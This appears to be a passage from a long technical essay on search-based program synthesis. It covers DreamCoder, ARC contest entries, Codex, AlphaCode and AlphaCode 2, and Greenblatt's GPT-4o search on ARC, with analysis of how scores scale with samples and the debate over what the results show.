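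1. **Solve.** The system searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, in the order its guide recommends.
2. **Compress.** It looks for pieces that the solutions have in common and adds a piece to the library if this makes the library and the rewritten solutions shorter in total.
3. **Retrain.** It trains the guide on the tasks it has solved and on invented ones.

Compression is harder than looking for repeated text. For example, one early solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. They share an operation called *map*, which applies a given function to each element, but DreamCoder can find it only by rewriting both programs. It represents all of the roughly 10^14 ways to rewrite them in a data structure with about a million nodes, which takes minutes to build.

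DreamCoder needs invented tasks because it typically starts with 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a neural network. It builds random programs from its library, runs them to produce new problems and then solves those problems by search. The random programs improve as the library does. In a drawing domain, they produced mostly simple line segments at first and complex figures by the end.

Sorting a list shows how much a learned library can shorten a search. DreamCoder learned *filter*, used it to find the largest number in a list, used that to find the *n*th largest, and then sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The finished program has five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72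 years to find it.

On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The best competitor had solved 82.4% under the competition's limit of an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same limit. The extra compute therefore added about 5 percentage points, compared with about 76 from learning. The competition supplied a different hand-made library for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned.

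Ellis and colleagues tried DreamCoder in eight domains, including drawing, building towers of blocks and finding physical laws from numerical data. For the physics tasks, they supplied arithmetic and some general list operations. DreamCoder first built up operations on vectors, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of 60 laws and identities. They also ran plain enumeration for 24 hours per task in several domains, testing up to 400 million programs each time. DreamCoder solved more of the held-out tasks in every domain, with a median time of 15 seconds. Removing either the library or the guide made it worse.

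Training DreamCoder took about a day on 20 to 100 processors in most domains. In the most demanding experiment, it started with 20 introductory programming exercises and a few basic operations from the 1959 programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 exercises and rediscovered much of the standard toolkit of functional programming that textbooks teach. This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time.

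The system learned one domain at a time, and every domain had solutions that a short program could express exactly or almost exactly. People chose the training tasks, the starting operations and the type of network, such as one suited to images for the drawing tasks. The system also has to solve some tasks before the cycle can start, because the compression step needs existing solutions to work on.

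### The 2020 ARC contest

When Chollet released ARC, he suggested that deep learning could guide a program search through the puzzles. But the winner of the first contest, held on the competition website Kaggle in 2020, used only brute-force search. This contestant, called icecuber, solved about 20% of 100 hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, scored zero on the public evaluation tasks when asked for the answers directly.

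*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) describes the winning program as a search through chains of grid transformations drawn from a hand-written set of 142. Without pruning, 142 transformations make about 2.9 million chains of three steps and 407 million chains of four. Such a search can solve only tasks with very short solutions in its language, so much of the work was choosing transformations that made the solutions short. Another contestant searched a similar language with an evolutionary method and solved 3% of the tasks.

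The winning score may slightly overstate how well the method works. Contestants had three attempts per test grid, one more than today. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* also criticises the contest for having no private leaderboard. All 100 tasks counted towards the public leaderboard, so contestants could adjust their programs to the scores they saw there.

Brute-force search kept improving after the contest. Knoop and Chollet reported in October 2024 that refined versions had reached 36%, and one entry in that year's contest, by Agnis Liukis, reached 40%. Combining all the entries from 2020 would have scored 49%. These scores were also cheap, as the 2024 contest allowed each entry about ten dollars' worth of compute for all 100 tasks.

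These figures don't prove that brute force scales with compute, because none of them shows what a fixed language gains from a longer search. The scores rose largely because people kept improving the languages and operations that the programs searched. Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress after 2020 mainly to better domain-specific languages, in particular one by Michael Hodel. The combined entries brought together operations written by many people, as well as the computation of many searches.

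### Are these languages the knowledge Sutton warned against?

By Sutton's standard, the hand-written ARC languages look like a clear case of the mistake. People decided which transformations matter in the puzzles and built them in, and the resulting programs can do nothing except transform grids. The winner of the 2020 contest was not impressed either, and wrote, in a remark that Ferré quotes, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad human-like abilities.)

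Building knowledge into a solver is partly defensible, because ARC deliberately assumes what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children acquire before about age four. A solver has to get this knowledge from somewhere, just as a chess program needs the rules of chess. But core knowledge doesn't determine a particular list of 142 transformations, so if a better list raises the score, the score partly reflects the designer's skill.

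Ferré's own solver shows how slow this kind of work can be. It describes grids as coloured points and rectangles on a background and searches for the description that compresses the examples most. A year of improving the method and its models raised the number of solved training tasks from 5 to 29 out of 400. It solved 6 of the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder and which developers are not supposed to study.

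The more ambitious reply is that a system can learn its own language. In *Dreaming with ARC*, Banburski, Gandhi and colleagues (2020) criticised existing ARC solvers for relying on fixed libraries and applied DreamCoder to the puzzles. They first gave it six simple tasks, such as drawing a line or moving an object to the left. Its operations could draw and move only downwards, so each solution rotated the grid, applied the operation and rotated the grid back. From these solutions, DreamCoder's compression step extracted a function, "do this action to the left", that works with any action.

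They then supplied five operations (flip vertically, rotate clockwise, overlay two grids, stack two grids, take the left half) and 36 ARC training tasks involving symmetry. DreamCoder solved 16 tasks at first and 22 after several rounds of compression, with the same search time in each round. The functions it learned included a horizontal flip and an anticlockwise rotation. One of the hardest tasks it solved was to mirror a grid four ways, which takes a very long program using only the original five operations.

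This is a small result. Banburski and colleagues tested the system on the same 36 tasks it learned from, and people had chosen both the tasks and five operations suited to symmetry. Those operations solved 16 tasks without any learning. The experiment shows that a system can extend a hand-written language for grids, but not that a system can work without one.

DreamCoder's results elsewhere are a better answer to the charge, because the same procedure learned useful languages for text, drawings and physics. Yet Ellis and colleagues, unlike Sutton, recommend starting with rich built-in knowledge, including the concepts of objects and space that children have. They argue that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and one reason is that their run took a year of processor time. Sutton could answer that computing will get cheaper. If its price falls a hundredfold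 per decade, the rate Knoop and Chollet cite, a processor-year of 2020 computing would cost about as much in 2030 as four days of it did in 2020.

Cheaper compute would help DreamCoder more than it would help brute force, because DreamCoder uses part of its compute to shorten later searches. But DreamCoder was hard to extend to new domains, since each needed its own starting language, a set of suitable training tasks and a newly trained guide. A language model trained on a large amount of human code can guide search in many languages without being retrained for each one, and researchers have mostly taken this approach since.

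*NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) keeps the older design but takes a few programs from a language model before the search begins. The search then favours steps that those programs take in the same context, and it turns repeated fragments into new operations, much as DreamCoder does. Every operation keeps a minimum score, so a bad suggestion can delay a solution but can't exclude it. Using Hodel's hand-written language, the method solved 40% of ARC tasks, compared with 13% for the language model's own programs.

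## 2021 to 2023: AlphaCode and up to a million programs per contest problem

DeepCoder's network could choose only among 34 building blocks that its designers had defined. A language model trained on public code can write a whole program in Python or C++ from a description in English, so nobody has to design a DSL. It writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so it can guide the search.

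The results in this section are no longer state of the art. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which would have placed it second, according to Google DeepMind (2025). But the older experiments measured in unusual detail how much a search gains from sampling more programs.

### Codex and the value of a hundred tries

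*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, which OpenAI made by training its GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers tested it on HumanEval, 164 hand-written problems that each ask for a short function, such as one that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

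Much of that gain comes from problems on which the model is nearly always wrong. On one problem, a single sample from Codex is correct with probability 0.005, so a hundred samples include at least one correct program 39% of the time. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), from the same summer, reports a similar pattern on another set of problems, where many of the solved tasks had only one or two correct programs among 80 samples.

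The gain also depends on having tests. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples when tests were used to pick the right program. Without tests, choosing the sample with the highest average probability per token solved only 44.5%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how quickly Codex got worse on longer programs. They wrote descriptions that chained together operations from a list of 13 simple string operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each additional operation cut the share of correct samples by a factor of two to three. A blind search's success rate would fall by a factor of 13 with each operation, so Codex helped a great deal, but the decline was still exponential. The descriptions also named the operations, which contest problems never do. Codex solved 3.2% of the competition-level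 problems in a larger collection with 1,000 samples per problem.

### How AlphaCode works

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, took many more samples and chose among them more carefully. As Li and colleagues describe it, the system works in six steps:

1. The model first learns to predict 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in a dozen programming languages.
2. It then trains on 13,328 contest problems, most with hundreds of human solutions, both right and wrong. A label marks which are correct.
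3. For a new problem, it writes up to a million programs.
4. The system runs every program on the example tests in the problem description and discards those that fail, about 99% of the total.
5. It groups the remaining programs by behaviour.
6. It submits one program from each of the ten largest groups, beginning with the largest, until one passes the hidden tests.

A million samples are of little use if most repeat the same idea. AlphaCode therefore writes half of its programs in Python and half in C++. It also samples at a relatively high temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, much as square-root sampling does. In earlier tests of one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature rose from 0.2 with a single sample to 0.8 with a hundred.

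The third source of variety is a random difficulty rating and set of tags that AlphaCode puts above each problem. The tags name types of solution, such as "greedy" or "number theory". Contest problems have real ratings and tags, but contestants see neither until the contest is over, so AlphaCode makes them up. One problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. (2 and P - 1 will do, since both leave 1.) In about 2,000 samples, the model found 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force". Yet when Li and colleagues supplied the true tags for every problem, a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) solved 13.3% of problems, no more than the 13.5% it solved with fresh random tags for every sample. With one random set of tags per problem it solved 11.9%, so varying the tags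 between samples helped about as much as supplying the correct ones.

The grouping in step 5 resembles how a bottom-up search discards duplicates. A second model, trained for this purpose, generates new inputs from the problem statement. The right outputs for these inputs are unknown, but the system can still group programs that produce the same ones. Programs in large groups are likely to be correct, because correct programs produce the same outputs while wrong programs fail in different ways.

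On the "Backspace" problem, AlphaCode found a program that compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it skips two letters of the typed string, because pressing Backspace in place of a letter also deletes the letter before it. This avoids trying every combination of key presses.

For about 10% of the problems, none of the million samples passed even the example tests. This share fell from 18% for the smallest model to 8% for the largest.

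People supplied no list of useful operations, and the model guiding the search learned from text written for other purposes, which is close to what Sutton recommends. Li and colleagues varied the material used in the first stage of training and always followed it with training on contest problems. With 100,000 samples per problem, the billion-parameter model solved 10.5% of problems without a first stage, 21.5% after a first stage on GitHub code, and 21.2% after one on a collection of mostly ordinary text. But the contest solutions were indispensable, because a model trained only on GitHub code solved none of the validation problems with 13,000 samples each.

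### What a thousand times more samples bought

Contestants often publish their solutions, so a model may have seen the answer to an old problem. To guard against this, Li and colleagues used only training data that was public by 14 July 2021, and took the problems for validation (117) and testing (165) from after that date. When they instead split the problems at random, submitting one old solution from every training problem solved 4.1% of the validation problems, compared with none under the split by date.

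The table gives the share of validation problems that AlphaCode solved with at most ten submissions.

| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 9 billion | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with grouping by behaviour | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

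Li and colleagues describe the returns from more samples as roughly log-linear. Going from a thousand samples to a million takes about ten doublings, and it raised the 41-billion-parameter model's solve rate by 14.9 percentage points without grouping, or about 1.5 points per doubling. At that rate, solving 60% of the problems would have taken another 19 doublings, to about 500 billion programs per problem.

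Even that is optimistic, because the gains were shrinking. The first tenfold increase in samples added 7.0 points, the second 4.3 and the third 3.6. The gains shrink less when the system may submit every sample, so part of the slowdown comes from having to choose ten to submit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) later found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude.

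Larger models gained more from each doubling: 1.2 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3 for the 9-billion model and 1.5 for the 41-billion model. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using better models to counter the explosion in samples. With 10,000 samples, the 41-billion model came within half a point of the 1-billion model's result with a million.

However, the evidence that the slope rises with model size is weak. With programs grouped by behaviour, the 1-billion-parameter model's solve rate rose from 12.2% to 28.4%, or 1.6 points per doubling of samples, while the 41-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points per doubling. Each of the 117 problems accounts for almost a percentage point, and DeepMind had stopped training the largest model early to save compute.

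Each sample from a large model also takes more compute. If compute per sample is proportional to the number of parameters, one program from the 41-billion-parameter model takes as much as 37 from the 1-billion-parameter model. Using a hundredth as many samples would then cut compute by less than a factor of three. Li and colleagues found that the best model size grows with the compute available for sampling, so a small model can be the better choice when little compute is available.

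Search could also substitute for training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that a 300-million-parameter model with a million samples beat the 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand samples, although the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. The comparison makes search look somewhat better than it is, since a laboratory trains a model once but has to sample again for every new problem.

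Better methods let the model solve more problems with a tenth of the samples. Li and colleagues started from a plain 1-billion-parameter model and added improvements one at a time, including the labels for correct solutions, the random tags and the grouping of programs by behaviour. The plain version solved 15.2% of problems with 100,000 samples and 19.6% with a million. The improved version solved 18.0% with 10,000 samples and 24.1% with 100,000.

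### An audit of the checker

All these percentages depend on the hidden tests, which wrong programs can sometimes pass. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that the 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With the tests they had originally collected, 62% of these programs were wrong.

They then made new tests by altering the inputs of old ones, such as by changing a number slightly or swapping two characters. They kept a new test only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output on it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. This raised the average to about 200 tests per problem and cut the share of wrong programs to the 4% mentioned earlier.

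The improved tests were much worse at catching slow programs than wrong ones. In the second audit, 46% of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow for a real contest, compared with 88% in the first. The solve rates in the table are therefore too high by contest standards, perhaps by a lot, though the other samples may have included faster solutions to some of those problems.

The effect is clearest on the hardest problems. With 100,000 samples, the 41-billion-parameter model apparently solved 32% of the eight most difficult validation problems but only 8% of the problems two grades easier. It solved none of the twelve most difficult test problems. Li and colleagues blame slow programs and the small number of problems. More sampling cannot fix a weak checker, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that false positives limit accuracy however much compute is used.

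### Ten contests on Codeforces

Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests, has complete tests and enforces its time limits. Li and colleagues submitted AlphaCode's programs to ten of its contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. The contests had already ended, so the researchers simulated timing and penalties.

On average, 54.3% of the participants did better than AlphaCode. The figure ranged from 21% in its best contest to 74% in its worst. DeepMind's announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), puts the system at about the level of the median competitor and calls it "far from winning competitions".

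AlphaCode mostly solved the easy problems. Codeforces rates problems from 800 to 3500, and the hardest one AlphaCode solved was rated 1800. It solved that problem in only one of three runs, after 91 wrong submissions, when Li and colleagues had removed the limit of ten submissions. In another run it made 345 wrong submissions before solving a problem from the easiest grade. Removing the limit improved the average ranking only from 54.3% to 48.8%, while submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

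AlphaCode needed a very large amount of compute. The simulation assumes 7,500 of Google's AI chips running for the whole of each two-hour contest. In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems in the ten contests, an average of 10,000 chip-hours per solved problem.

### Davis's objections

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) called the system an astonishing accomplishment but said it involved a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet". He wrote that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them.

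He drew two conclusions. The first is that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. AlphaCode took a million samples to solve about a third of the problems, with programs of about 20 lines, so a 200-line program, a normal assignment for a second-year student, might take 10^60. This estimate matches the earlier formula for guided search. If 20 equally hard lines take a million samples, the model gets each line right about half the time, and 200 such lines would take 2^200 samples, or about 10^60.

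Davis added that nobody could be sure without an experiment. The Codex test with chained operations supports exponential growth in the number of samples needed, but 10^60 is probably far too high. Many lines in a contest program only read the input, and a model rarely gets those wrong. Students also test a long program in parts as they write it. If a 200-line assignment splits into ten functions of 20 lines, each with its own tests, the same rate gives ten searches of a million samples each. But someone has to work out how to split the assignment and write the tests, and AlphaCode could do neither.

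Davis also estimated that without the example tests, AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work. The results of Li and colleagues support his main point. When they skipped filtering by the example tests and submitted ten samples at random, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples they drew. This dependence on tests matters more for generality than the length of programs does, because it limits the gains from more compute to problems that come with a usable checker.

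Davis also noted that people had written the filtering and selection code by hand. This is weak evidence against a general method, because running a program and comparing its output with the expected output takes no knowledge of contests, and the model that generates inputs for the grouping step was itself trained.

Davis's remarks on the test conditions are more troublesome. Some problems have several valid answers, and for these Li and colleagues replaced the example output with the one most human solutions gave. Contestants don't have that information, and Li and colleagues say it affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved. Davis later added that every problem he had looked at used the same input format, with the number of test cases on the first line, so AlphaCode might fail on a different format.

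Another experiment suggests that AlphaCode could write some programs easily enough but used many of its samples to guess which program to write. Li and colleagues rewrote five problems so that the description made the required calculation explicit. In one, a schoolgirl named Mocha repeatedly changes a list of numbers to make its largest value as small as possible, and the answer is the bitwise AND of all the numbers. When the description simply asked for that operation, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to over 55%. On another problem it rose from 1% to 85%, which cut the average number of samples needed about ninetyfold.

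### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) describes a successor built on Gemini Pro, a newer and more general language model. The search had changed little. AlphaCode 2 still drew up to a million samples per problem, ran them on the example tests, grouped them by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It generated only C++ programs, used several differently trained versions of the model for variety, and used a second Gemini model to estimate which program in each group was most likely to be correct.

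AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants and that the original would have beaten 46%. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million, which makes it over 10,000 times more sample-efficient. The reduction in compute is probably smaller, but outsiders can't calculate it because Google DeepMind doesn't report how much compute each sample takes.

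None of the rise from 25% to 43% came from a larger search, since both systems had a million samples. Google DeepMind credits Gemini Pro with significant gains in both writing programs and choosing among them. But the training data had also changed, to about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, followed by a second, higher-quality set. No published experiment runs the new model with the old data or without the scoring model, so Gemini's own share of the improvement is unknown. The figures support attributing the rise to better learning only in the broad sense of model, data and scorer together.

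AlphaCode 2 gained about as much from each doubling of samples as its predecessor had. Its score rose by 18 points between 100 samples and a million, which is 13 doublings, or about 1.4 points per doubling. The 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode model gained 1.3 points per doubling with grouping. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests that better guidance of the search raised scores at every sample count without much increasing the gain per doubling. Google DeepMind still considered the system too costly to operate at scale.

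By Davis's arithmetic, if AlphaCode needed a million samples where AlphaCode 2 needed 100, the chance of getting each line of a 20-line program right rose from 0.5 to about 0.8. At those rates, a 200-line program written in one go and tested only at the end would take AlphaCode 2 10^20 samples, compared with 10^60 for AlphaCode.

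## 2024: thousands of Python programs per ARC puzzle, and the dispute over what they showed

AlphaCode's models trained on thousands of contest problems before attempting new ones. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried a similar search on ARC-AGI using GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without extra training. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reports that sampling and revising about 8,000 Python programs per task solved half of a set of public puzzles.

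These scores are now out of date, since four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on the private tasks of the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. But Greenblatt also measured separately what more samples, better prompts and revision each contributed. ARC's organisers used his figures to argue that this kind of search cannot scale, and both sides claimed his result as support for their view of language models.

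### How the search worked

GPT-4o received each task as images and as text, after several examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand. The whole prompt came to about 30,000 tokens. The search then went as follows:

1. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule in words and wrote a Python function to carry it out. It did this 5,120 times per task, using four versions of the prompt.
2. A Python interpreter ran every program on the demonstrations.
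3. If fewer than 32 programs reproduced all the demonstrations, the system picked 12 that had failed but come close.
4. GPT-4o received the code of each of these, its actual output and the correct output, and tried to fix it. This produced another 3,040 programs.
5. The system ran the programs that reproduced every demonstration on the test input, and submitted the three most common answers.

The last step uses a vote because a program that reproduces every demonstration can still fail on the test input, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out.

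The system found the near misses by counting the cells each program got wrong. This gives partial credit, which is rare in programming contests, but it can be misleading. Many ARC tasks change only a few cells, so a program that returns its input unchanged gets most of the grid right. Greenblatt rejected any answer identical to the test input, because that is never correct in ARC.

Much of Greenblatt's effort went into helping GPT-4o read the grids. The model could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, and it read even 8 by 8 grids poorly. He added text that listed the coordinates of every coloured shape and, where input and output were the same size, the cells that had changed. He used separate prompts for tasks that change the size of the grid and tasks that don't.

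The method solved 50% of 100 tasks from the public evaluation set with three guesses per task, and 48% with two. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. On 100 tasks from the easier training set, it solved 72%, where crowd workers had averaged 85%. Nobody had measured human performance on the evaluation tasks, but Greenblatt guessed that typical crowd workers would solve about 70%.

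Some of these tasks are hard for people too. In one he shows as representative, a light-blue rectangle covers part of a symmetrical pattern and the solver has to supply the hidden patch. One reader looked at it for three minutes without finding the rule. Others proposed copying the patch from its mirror image, until someone noticed that in the test grid the mirror image lies partly beyond the edge. The solver therefore also has to use another symmetry of the pattern.

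### What samples, prompts and revision each bought

With his best prompt and no revision, Greenblatt solved 30% of the evaluation tasks with 1,024 samples and 34% with 2,048. A line fitted to his results from eight samples upwards rises by about 3 points per doubling, roughly twice the rate for AlphaCode on contest problems. If the line continues, these are the distances to two higher scores:

34% to 50%: 16 / 3 = 5.3 doublings, or about 83,000 samples per task

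34% to 85%: 51 / 3 = 17 doublings, or about 268 million samples per task

Greenblatt's own estimate for 50%, from the unrounded fit, is 100,000 samples. He got there with 8,160 because he didn't rely on sampling alone.

| Method | Samples to reach 37% | Samples to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt only | 43,000 (estimate) | 1.5 million (estimate) |
| Best prompt only | 4,096 (estimate) | 100,000 (estimate) |
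| Four prompts together | 5,120 | not estimated |
| Four prompts, then revision | not measured | 8,160 |

Better prompts and a better text version of the grids cut the number of samples needed to reach 37% about tenfold, and the number needed to reach 50% about fifteenfold. The reduction is larger at the higher target because the best prompt's line is slightly steeper as well as higher. A better guide should have this effect, but the evidence is weak because both estimates for 50% lie far beyond the sample counts Greenblatt ran.

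Mixing four versions of the prompt for variety did not improve the results here. Together they did about as well as Greenblatt would expect from 4,096 samples of the best version alone.

Revision made the largest difference, and Greenblatt was surprised by how much it helped. The 3,040 revised programs raised the score from 37% to 50%. According to the fitted line, sampling the same number of new programs from the best prompt would have added 2 to 3 points. Revision fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures on both the evaluation and the training tasks. Greenblatt thought a second round might also help but didn't run one. Later searches built on earlier programs much more heavily.

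The cost of Greenblatt's entry is uncertain. He said he spent around $40,000 on OpenAI's models for the whole project and used the money inefficiently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the same sum as the cost of his entry, so its figure probably includes his development runs. In replies to readers on Redwood Research's blog, he said the average response was about 600 tokens, which comes to nearly five million tokens of output per task. He estimated that he had used over a thousand times more compute per task than earlier work on ARC, and said the earlier methods might also have improved with that much.

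### ARC Prize's check

The 50% result had two weaknesses besides the small sample. The public tasks are on GitHub, so GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included them. Greenblatt's title also claimed "SoTA" (state of the art) based on a comparison with a system that had scored 34% on private tasks. A reader pointed out that the same system had scored 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt agreed, and wrote that he wouldn't have made the claim if he had known.

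ARC Prize then ran his method itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast a few days before Greenblatt's post, its co-founder Mike Knoop had said that a closed model scoring above 50% would probably persuade the organisers to allow more compute. The competition barred closed models and kept compute low, but a new leaderboard accepted both, with a cost limit of $10,000. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores:

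| System | Public evaluation tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Brute-force winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 9% | 5% |

Greenblatt's score did not fall on tasks kept off the internet, which is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't recalling solutions. The 2020 program's score fell by more than half on the same tasks. ARC Prize suspected that the public tasks were easier and that some solvers had adapted too closely to them, but it couldn't separate the two causes.

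The 42% is below the original 50% at least partly because the entry sampled only 2,048 programs per task. Greenblatt had meanwhile improved the method, and he reported that the new version solved 36% of evaluation tasks with about 256 samples and two guesses. Doubling the samples three more times, at 3 points per doubling, would give 45%, close to what ARC Prize measured.

### "Over 100 million programs"

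ARC Prize drew a discouraging conclusion from Greenblatt's log-linear curve. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) first set out the argument in September 2024, and Knoop and Chollet repeated it in October. They argue that any brute-force search produces such a curve, because the compute it needs grows exponentially. Beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task. A large enough data centre could generate them, but the expense rules the method out for practical systems. People solve the same puzzles by noticing a few possible rules and checking them, and Knoop and Chollet count such efficiency as part of intelligence.

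The figure of 100 million is a fair reading of Greenblatt's data. The simple calculation above gives 268 million samples for a score of 85%, the competition's target. If revision keeps repairing a fifth of the failures, the first round only has to solve about 81% of the tasks, which takes some 110 million samples. But this estimate extends the straight line by nearly 16 doublings, and Greenblatt expected the line to fail within ten, since a score can't pass 100%. He also tried a curve in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. It fitted slightly worse, and at the rate he observed around 34%, reaching 85% would take roughly ten trillion samples.

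Blind and guided searches can both give a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the shape of the curve doesn't show that Greenblatt's method was brute force. The two differ in where the line starts and how steeply it rises, and GPT-4o's programs solved a third of the tasks within a few thousand tries.

The objection that the method is too expensive weakens as compute gets cheaper. If compute keeps getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, 100 million programs will cost as much in the mid-2040s as Greenblatt's 8,160 did in 2024. Cheaper hardware alone would add about 6.6 doublings, or 20 points, per decade for as long as the trend held. So the method scales in Sutton's sense, but anyone who relied on cheaper hardware would have waited about twenty years to solve a benchmark that was solved much sooner.

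In the meantime, it was mostly the guide and the search that changed, not the number of samples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. By 2025 a search that evolves programs and keeps a growing library of them had reached 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per task, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Knoop and Chollet were therefore right that there were better uses of compute than drawing more samples from GPT-4o. Knoop had also forecast in October 2024 that the solution would come from an outsider and not from a commercial laboratory training massive models, but within two months that looked doubtful.

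### Whether the search or the model deserves the credit

Before the result, Chollet had said on the podcast that language models store many program fragments but can recombine them only in shallow ways, and he had again proposed a program search guided by a deep learning model. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned that Greenblatt and a colleague were already getting about 25% by having Claude 3 Opus write Python, Chollet said that adding a code interpreter was legitimate.

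Chollet could therefore claim the final result as a vindication. In remarks that a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, he says that generating many programs, running each one and keeping those that work is program synthesis. The language model supplies intuition about where to look. He calls the combination "neurosymbolic", meaning it joins a neural network to a system that follows explicit rules, here the Python interpreter.

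Greenblatt takes the result as evidence against Chollet's claim that language models do not really learn anything new while they run. GPT-4o saw only a few demonstrations of each rule, yet the right program appeared among several thousand attempts. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would achieve nothing, so GPT-4o must have taken something useful from the demonstrations before the checker ran any program.

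The arithmetic supports him on this point. Choosing one program out of 8,160 supplies at most 13 bits of information, because 2^13 is 8,192. A program of only 20 steps with 20 options at each step takes 86 bits to specify, and Python offers far more options than that. Nearly all of the information in a successful program therefore came from the model. (Much of it is just ordinary Python, which any good code model can write without having understood the puzzle.)

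Yet those 13 bits mattered a great deal to the score. Greenblatt's fitted line implies that his best prompt would have solved only about 10% of the tasks with eight samples, compared with 34% for 2,048. On the semi-private tasks, GPT-4o scored 5% without the search and the 2020 program scored 17% without a language model, while Greenblatt's combination scored 43%. These aren't clean comparisons, since the direct attempts had minimal prompts and the 2020 program searched a different language. But the gaps are large enough to show that neither the model nor the search was solely responsible for the result.

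It is harder to decide whether GPT-4o "learned" the rules. Chollet argued in October that models fetch memorised programs that match the prompt. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Language models could decode shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. Greenblatt's experiment can't distinguish this from learning, because it counts correct programs without showing how the model arrived at them. But ARC's tasks are supposed to be new, so a model that only fetches programs must at least be combining pieces of them usefully.

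Chollet's expectations about the search were less accurate. He told Patel that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part", and that adding memory by scaling models was the easy part. Greenblatt built his search in about six days. It sampled programs, ran them, did one round of repairs and took a vote, which was enough to solve half of the public tasks.

The argument over the word "neurosymbolic" was partly about what would count as evidence. Greenblatt replied that if any use of a Python interpreter qualifies, claiming that neurosymbolic methods are necessary means very little. Human programmers are also much worse at their job without an interpreter. One reader answered that a model that solved ARC by writing out the grids directly would still refute the claim. This is a reasonable test, but Chollet's later use of the terms made it harder to apply. The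 programmer Simon Willison quotes him describing o3, too, as a form of "deep learning-guided program search", in which the "programs" are the model's own chains of reasoning in ordinary language. If written reasoning is a program, almost any model that thinks before it answers is doing program search, and no ARC score could count against the theory.

A better test would change one component and keep the rest. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called egg syntax proposed putting an older or smaller model into the same system. If the score collapsed, a substantial part of the performance must have come from the model. Greenblatt expected it to collapse, and wrote that the method wouldn't work at all without GPT-4o or a model of similar ability. All of his published results use GPT-4o, though, so they show the effect of more samples and better prompts but not of a better model.

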